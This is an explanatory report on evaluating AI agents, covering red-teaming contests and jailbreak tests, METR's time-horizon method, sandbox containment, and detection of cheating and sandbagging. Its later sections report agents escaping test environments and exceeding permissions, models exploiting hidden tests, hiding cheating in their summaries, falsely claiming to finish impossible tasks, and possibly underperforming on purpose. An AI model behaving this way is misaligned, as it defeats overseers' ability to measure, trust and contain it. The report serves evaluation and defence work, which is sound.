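*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes what was then the largest public red-teaming contest. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes between 8 March and 6 April 2025. The contest ran on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan AI, and the contest's sponsors included AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

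The contestants attacked agents in 44 simulated deployments, each with its own tools and rules. The agents were built on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid. Contestants tried to make the agents leak confidential information, adopt forbidden objectives, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. Automated judges made the first decision on each submission, and human experts from the government institutes could settle appeals.

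The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every target behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat. The higher rate is a concern for agents that read email or web pages, because users can't vet everything those agents read.

The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks caused violations in 20% to 60% of behaviours. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most agents had failed on nearly all of them. These results apply to an attacker who starts with attacks that have already worked on at least one model, and someone starting without them would need longer.

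Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same developer often had similar weaknesses. A firm that uses one agent to check another should therefore not assume that they will fail independently.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the contest results with scores on a test of difficult science questions. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Zou and colleagues also found little benefit from extra reasoning, which helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

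The contest provides weaker evidence for ranking models because contestants chose what to attack. OpenAI's o3 also joined late, after contestants had practiced, which may have raised its failure rate.

### Agents in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first contest, ran another that covered only indirect injections. This time an attack generally succeeded only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

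Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 139 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and about 8 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference matters, especially if the firm can detect and block someone who keeps trying. But if hostile text reached the firm's agent ten times a day, even a 0.5% success rate would mean a 78% chance of at least one success in 30 days.

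Participants kept finding successful attacks throughout the contest, roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so a larger budget would probably have produced more.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the first contest and 3.2% in the second. These similar rates don't show that robustness stayed the same, because the second contest used different scenarios and set a harder goal for the attackers.

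Results for newer models depend heavily on where the agent works. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, which puts the failure rate for attacks of that kind below about 1.5%. In the graphical interface, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, so the best models are improving, at least against known attacks. The coding result is somewhat reassuring for the firm with the coding agent, but the firm would need a new test before letting the agent use a web browser.

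### The test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards

Universal jailbreaks have also become harder to find, at least for some systems. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Progress was much slower outside biology, and AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

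GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had several layers of defence against cyber misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and a separate monitor scanned conversations and blocked dangerous responses. OpenAI could also restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it reserved some abilities for verified security professionals.

AISI tested these safeguards before the launch, using a set of malicious cyber requests that OpenAI supplied. According to OpenAI, AISI found a universal jailbreak that obtained prohibited content for every request, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop.

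OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards and gave AISI another version to test. But that version had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI had also commissioned attacks from other outside experts, and it reported that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak those experts had found.

The test showed that skilled attackers could defeat the earlier version in a working day. It did not show that they could defeat the version OpenAI released, but AISI did not confirm that they couldn't. Blocking the jailbreaks from the other campaigns is useful evidence about those attacks, but much weaker evidence about new ones.

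The six-hour figure is also a single measurement. Another expert might have needed two hours or twenty, and anyone who obtained the finished jailbreak could have used it without repeating the work.

### What a clean result is worth

If a red team finds a failure and can reproduce it, that proves this version of the system can fail in that way. Finding no failure is weaker evidence that none exists, because the attackers may have lacked skill, time or luck. Similarly, a capability test gives stronger evidence when the system succeeds at a task than when it fails.

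Anthropic writes in its summary of safety tests for Claude Fable 5.1 that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and the statement's value depends on how hard people looked.

One reply is that a negative result becomes informative once the testers state what resources they used and what kind of attacker they assumed. A buyer learns almost nothing from "We found nothing," but gets some idea of how much effort an attack would take from "Three experienced testers with ordinary customer access spent 40 hours each and found nothing." Security engineers accept this kind of claim about safes and locks, which are rated by how long they resist a skilled attacker with particular tools.

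OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in July, describes the company's search for failures in unusual detail. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10% of tasks, and on none after further fixes. Four private red teams also tested the system over more than a month, and OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch.

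AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

AISI's testers had advantages that criminals lack. They could read the conversation monitor's reasoning and see immediately how it classified their attempts. But the private red teams had these advantages too, so they can't fully explain why AISI kept finding more failures. AISI also tested over several rounds while OpenAI was changing the system, so its successes don't show that every fix failed. They do show that even after many GPU-hours or weeks of testing, a system may still be vulnerable to a different group of experts.

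The reply therefore works for a modest claim. A buyer can infer from a clean result with a stated budget that attackers like the testers, with similar access, probably couldn't break that version quickly. The comparison with locks is weaker for software because a jailbreak can easily spread to thousands of people. The 10-minute attack in AISI's comparison was quick because someone had already published the weakness. A result can also become outdated when attackers learn something new, even if the system hasn't changed.

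AISI has broken every system it has tested, so red teams can often keep attacking until they succeed. Reporting how long that took, who did it and what access they had is more useful than reporting a clean result. A team that must stop earlier should report how much effort it spent and which approaches it tried.

### How results mislead

The easiest way to get a reassuring result is to use weak attackers. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. If a vendor reports that 50 testers failed to break its system, it may be that none of them were that skilled. The buyer should ask whether the testers have broken comparable systems before. If they haven't, the vendor could give them an older version of the system with a known weakness and see whether they find it.

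The choice of denominator can also make a system look safer. Participants in the same contest could try an attack several times before submitting it to the judges, so the 8,648 successful attacks amount to 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Comparing one vendor's rate per attempt with another's rate per submission is therefore misleading.

Even a successful attack can be disputed when people disagree about what counts as harm. Shortly after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. Developers benefit from a strict definition and people seeking credit benefit from a loose one, so the best protection is to agree on the criteria before testing starts.

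Anthropic has since acknowledged that there is no agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, and it has proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity. The score depends on how much ability an attacker gains beyond what existing tools provide, how many tasks the jailbreak works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. For example, a jailbreak that revealed a serious software flaw in 2021, before anyone knew about it, would score highly, but one that reveals the same flaw today scores zero because ordinary scanners detect it. This makes sense as a measure of risk, but a score of zero doesn't mean that the safeguards worked, so a report should say separately whether the attacker got past them.

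Red teams can also test a configuration that differs from the finished product. OpenAI runs its jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6 on the model without the full set of safeguards that customers encounter. This is a sensible way to measure the model's own resistance, but it gives a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed on the product. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. The share of these attacks that gets through Sol's complete defences could be lower than 41%, because the monitors may block many responses that the model fails to refuse.

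The reverse mistake is to test a protected product and then trust the underlying model in a deployment that lacks the same protections. In tests of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, persistent experts got the model itself to fail, but a separate classifier caught the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. A version without that classifier would lack that protection. The problem is worst for models with published weights, since anyone who runs one can leave out the monitors and cheaply remove the trained refusals. A firm that plans to run such a model on its own servers should therefore attack the system it has built, with the filters and permissions it will use in deployment.

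## Testing agents on tasks that take hours or days

A coding agent can do well on a benchmark, withstand red-teaming and still fail at a long task. It may misread an error message in the first hour and build on that mistake for the next three, or lose track of what it has already tried. Evaluators measure how much an agent can do without help by giving it a complete task in a realistic environment and comparing its results with those of skilled people.

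### Running the test

The evaluator first builds an environment, which consists of a computer with the files, tools and instructions a person would need for the job, and a way to score the result. METR draws most of its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Each task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

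#### Timing people

METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, successful attempts of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours, while the ordinary average would be 5. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates its length.

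These professionals start each task without prior context, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the code could be much faster. If the firm with the coding agent times its own engineers on its own projects, its "two-hour task" may be a good deal harder than METR's.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) confirms that the times are noisy. In its analysis, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's estimated true length, and 80% of the estimates made without timing anyone fall within a factor of four. The objection is strongest for long tasks, because as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

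If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every agent's score would be twice as high as it should be, but the measured rate of improvement would still be correct. If the testers were slow mainly on the longest tasks, the measured rate would be wrong too.

#### Harness, budget and repeated attempts

Evaluators choose the harness using a small set of practice tasks, fix any failures unrelated to the agent's ability, and then move to the scored tasks. In a 2024 protocol, METR advised giving the agent a computing budget of at least twice what the human labour would cost. An eight-hour task at $150 an hour would need a budget of at least $2,400.

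An evaluator can check afterwards whether the token budget was large enough by plotting success against tokens used. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the result much.

METR now runs each task six times, because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. That makes about 1,000 runs per model. The runs should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review the results.

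#### Reading the transcripts

A program scores most runs, but METR's 2024 protocol also calls for a person to look at each run that fell short of full marks and work out why. The agent may have made a mistake, or the task may have been impossible.

When METR reviewed failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven tasks with problems such as ambiguous instructions or a need for tools that the agent didn't have. Excluding these tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that this procedure is biased, because a reviewer who reads only failures will find only the errors that hurt the agent. Reviewers therefore need to read successful runs too, partly because cheating can inflate the result. GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to 6 when METR disqualified the runs in which it had cheated.

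Transcripts also show progress that pass/fail scores don't capture. METR had the agent write a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, a task that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and scored the work by hand. All five attempts failed, as GPT-5's had, but one got noticeably further than GPT-5 did.

As a last check, METR's protocol recommends looking at how the success rate varies across tasks. It should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall as tasks get longer. If an agent fails many two-minute tasks but passes many eight-hour ones, it more likely has a problem with its harness than an unusual mix of abilities.

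### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed summarising all these runs in one number, the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

METR gets this number by fitting a curve to each agent's results. The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes people a time t:

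p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h/t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon and s is the slope. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen, lowers the log-odds of success by s. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. METR writes the same formula with natural logarithms and slope β, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling corresponds to a β of about 0.87.

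Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The agent reaches that rate on tasks 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than 8 hours, so its 80% horizon is 8/2^2.31, or about 1.6 hours.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
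| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The slope in the invented example is realistic. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes for 50% success and about 30 minutes for 80%, which implies a slope of 0.57. A steeper curve would mean a more dependable agent. With a slope of 1.2, the example agent, whose 50% horizon is 8 hours, would have an 80% horizon of 3.6 hours. A buyer should therefore ask for both the 50% and 80% horizons.

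Many jobs need a success rate above 80%. The formula gives the agent in the example a 99% horizon of just over two minutes, but that figure is unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

METR fits the curve by finding the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Similar tasks each count for less, so a large family of them can't dominate the fit. METR then repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and attempts from its data, refitting the curve each time. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

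#### What the number means

The hours in an eight-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An agent with an eight-hour time horizon may succeed consistently on some eight-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

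The time horizon also applies only to a particular kind of work. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves are very different, and it expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

One criticism is that a fixed success rate is the wrong standard, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. Requiring 80% success on a week-long project may demand more of an agent than most professionals could deliver. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with human success rates at each task length instead, and finds faster progress towards human level when it does so. The comparison is sensible in principle, but the available data are poor. METR gives little weight to its human success rates because its testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks, so some may have given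 up on tasks they could have completed.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from AISI, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

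| Model | Old 50% horizon | New 50% horizon | New confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. Since 2024, the horizon had doubled every 89 days on the new tasks, compared with every 109 days on the old ones. At those rates, it would grow about 17-fold in a year on the new tasks and about 10-fold on the old ones. The two trends are based on mostly the same models, and METR attributes most of the changes in their estimates to the new mix of tasks and random noise. A forecast that extends the trend several years ahead therefore depends heavily on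 METR's choice of tasks. The trend since 2019 still shows a doubling about every seven months, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The choice of curve can also produce odd estimates. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although the changed results describe a better agent, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell because the standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the whole curve shallower and raise its estimates for long tasks. Removing those failures lowered the estimates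 again.

Leaving out the tasks METR has made public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

#### The limit at 16 hours

To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, evaluators need enough tasks that it fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, so few tasks remained to set an upper bound. METR estimated the length at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

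Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR then noted in its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, none of which takes people longer than 30 hours.

An evaluator can find the limit of what a set of tasks can measure before any agent reaches it. In 2025, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. Its time horizon was about 10 hours, or about 15½ hours without the seven problematic tasks. No real agent was that good, so an estimate close to this level would have been a sign that the tasks were nearing the limit of what they could measure.

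For newer models, people have used extrapolation to estimate how long a task the models can complete. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived it from Anthropic's internal index of model capability, not from runs on tasks of that length.

There is direct evidence that agents can finish some kinds of much longer projects. MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with the research group Epoch AI, asks an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. The agents can easily check their progress by comparing the two programs' behaviour, which isn't possible in most long projects.

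METR has since started using longer and less tidy tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September on five difficult tasks, including one on judging conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a wider update on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. It found continued exponential improvement in some abilities and weaker performance where the work required judgement.

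### How the setup changes the result

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

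Astra's 100% shows that it can solve these games with suitable support, and its 70.3% allows a comparison with models that had the same support. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of Astra. Comparing Fable's 79% with Astra's 100% would reverse that order, because those two scores come from different setups.

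Results with an adapted harness are good evidence of an agent's ability if the harness provides general help, such as a way to keep notes, but they would be weaker evidence if its designers had built in knowledge of the games. Readers therefore need a description of the harness as well as its name.

The developer's own harness isn't always the best one. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and measured a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual harness. The tasks weren't identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different way of working. OpenAI now asks evaluators to include a run in Codex when they test its models, because customers are likely to use it. That is a reasonable minimum, but METR's result shows why a capability test should also try other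 harnesses.

The same feature can also help in one test and not in another. One example is *compaction*, which shortens the record of a long session while keeping what the agent still needs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on simulated hacking exercises. In METR's earlier test, a simple harness with automatic compaction did worse than the usual harness, though METR had spent much less time refining the simple one.

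#### Budget and cost

Larger token budgets help most when the agent can tell whether it has succeeded, as it often can in hacking. This may explain why raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% in AISI's simulated hacking exercise.

OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an agent succeeds on 10% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $500 on average. That may be a bargain for an attacker who can recognise success immediately, but it probably isn't for a firm that would also have to pay an engineer to inspect ten attempts to find the good one.

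METR has proposed an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

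METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain because it relies on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model. But the approach avoids two problems with the time horizon. A better agent can always score higher, because there is no list of tasks to exhaust, and partial improvements count toward the result.

### Whether successful work is usable

A program can check that new code passes its tests, but a firm also needs code that its engineers can understand and maintain. METR compared the two standards in August 2025. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests on 38% of them, but none of its work was ready to use without changes. METR concluded that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

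The problem has not been limited to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is an old model by now. In SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, agents try to fix real bugs in open-source software. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, reports that maintainers of such projects rejected half of the fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, objecting to poor code quality and violations of the projects' conventions.

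Some automatic checks accept wrong answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench, had too few tests to catch some wrong fixes, and that the customer-service benchmark τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. Such errors could make an agent's performance look up to 100% better or worse in relative terms.

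Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for people who build or choose agent benchmarks. It asks them to confirm that:

- an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test
- a passing score really means that the agent completed the task
- the report discloses the benchmark's known weaknesses and how they affect the results

Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, reduced the overestimation of performance by 33%. An evaluator can start by running an agent that does nothing, which takes little effort. If that agent passes any tasks, the scoring is broken.

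#### Results from real workplaces

Companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at work that their staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

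These are large improvements, but the rates are much lower than one would expect from the time horizon. Naam calculates that at 80% success, agents handle real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from METR's scale are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

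Part of this gap comes from how people count the hours. Company staff know their own systems, and Naam mentions one estimate that such experts may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave gaps of about four times at Google and three times at OpenAI. The horizons in Naam's comparison are also extrapolations, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

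The rest probably reflects the work itself. Witkin points to differences that METR's researchers had listed between their tasks and real ones. The tasks involve no other people or agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few. Real tasks also often lack a clear specification, and an agent that guesses wrong about what its user wants will fail however well it writes code.

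Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models are improving at this, however. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

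The firm needs to know how much of its engineers' time the agent saves. Suppose a job takes an engineer four hours and the agent's work passes the tests half the time. If checking each attempt takes 30 minutes and the engineer has to redo every failed job, the engineer spends an average of 30 minutes plus half of four hours, or 2.5 hours, per job. If the work that passes also needs an hour of tidying up, the average rises to 3 hours. The saving falls from 1.5 hours to 1, even though the test results are the same. The firm should therefore record checking and repair time during its trial.

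### Containment

An evaluator who gives an agent hours to work also has to keep it inside the test environment. This is most important in cyber evaluations, where the agent's task is to break into computers. The evaluator may have weakened the agent's safeguards so that refusals don't hide what it can do, and a large budget lets the agent try many approaches. If the environment has a way out, the agent may reach systems whose owners never agreed to take part.

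In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to a report OpenAI also published on a breach of its own infrastructure during a cyber evaluation on 19 July. METR is investigating this year's hacking incidents involving AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

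OpenAI has quantified one change, an increase in staff effort. Documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew significantly faster after the company responded to the incident. This indicates that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but more staff time doesn't by itself make a test environment secure.

Agents can leave a test environment without being malicious. In its *Progress Report*, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish them or appear to. Its examples of exceeding permissions include breaking out of test environments and using security flaws to get onto the internet. Evaluators therefore need barriers that work even if an agent ignores instructions to stay inside.

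The safest starting point is to block all outside connections and enforce the block from a machine that the agent can't control. The environment should contain no real passwords or customer data, and no accounts that work elsewhere. Before the first run, security staff should try to break out of the environment themselves. During the runs, any attempt to connect outside should trigger an alert to someone with the authority to stop the test at once. The plan should also name who will contact the owner of an outside system if the barriers fail.

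Isolation can make a test less realistic. A coding agent that can't download ordinary software packages may fail at a task it would complete in normal use, so the evaluator would underestimate it. The evaluator can solve most of this problem by putting copies of the necessary packages and websites inside the test environment, though preparing them takes time. If a task requires the live internet, the evaluator can allow a short list of addresses and accept that each one is a possible way out of the environment.

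The firm needs similar precautions for its own trial, even though it isn't testing hacking. It should give the coding agent a copy of the repository with fake passwords and no access to the live product. If the agent then deletes the wrong database, it will ruin only that test run.

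## Checking whether the system cheated, held back or knew it was being tested

An agent that breaks rules to finish a hard task may also break them to get a good score, and then the score no longer measures the ability being tested. A capable model may also hold back deliberately, or behave better than usual because it recognises the test. Evaluators can't detect any of this from the score alone, so OpenAI recommends that they check samples for such behaviour in every assessment and report how confirmed cases affected the scoring.

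### Cheating

METR counts a run as cheating if the agent raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

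The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends heavily on how those runs count.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent tries a 16-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator leaves out the cheating runs, and 83% if cheating counts as success. If it had cheated all six times, leaving those runs out would remove the task from the data.

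This happened with several long tasks in METR's test. Those tasks matter because only tasks that an agent sometimes fails can rule out a very long horizon. Without enough of them, the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. Leaving runs out may also bias the estimate upwards. If agents cheat mostly when stuck, many of the missing runs would otherwise have been failures.

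METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the 16 hours or so that METR's tasks can measure reliably. The lowest, 11.3 hours, assumes that the agent would have failed every time it cheated. It may be too low, because an agent may take a shortcut even when it could have done the work, or too high, if METR missed some of the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A reader who relied on that figure might conclude that OpenAI's newest model had fallen behind, which the test can't establish.

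METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and would not enable fully automated AI research. That seems reasonable, but the outside evaluation therefore relied partly on the developer's own measurements.

Cheating affected the estimate for GPT-5.4 much less. Counting the cases where human reviewers found cheating as successes would have roughly doubled its estimate, from about 6 hours to 13. Doing the same for GPT-5.6 Sol raises the estimate more than 23-fold. A correction for cheating is useful when the result still falls within a fairly narrow range.

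#### Finding and preventing it

Before a run, evaluators should look for the shortcuts OpenAI warns about, such as hidden answer files the agent can reach and repository histories that contain the correct fix. The instructions should also state which strategies are forbidden, because METR believes the exact wording affects how often models cheat.

When reviewers read the successful runs, they should start with the long tasks, which affect the estimate most. If they find a shortcut, the best response is to close it and rerun the task. A success without a shortcut then demonstrates the ability directly, and nobody has to decide how to count the old run. This takes time, though, and the agent may find another shortcut.

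An agent's summary does not reliably show whether it cheated. AISI gave models machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or omitted its cheating when describing its solution to the user, though in its reasoning it called the same strategy cheating. It also appeared to anticipate how evaluators might check its work, and in some cases took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid those checks.

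Impossible tasks are useful because any claim of success must be false. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. OpenAI reports that the model falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. The firm with the coding agent could include a similar task in its trial, such as a bug that the agent lacks the permissions to fix, where the right response is to report the obstacle.

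### Holding back

Sandbagging matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score may lead to a release with weaker safeguards. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic considered in its August 2026 risk report that a misaligned model might underperform to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct a model to do badly.

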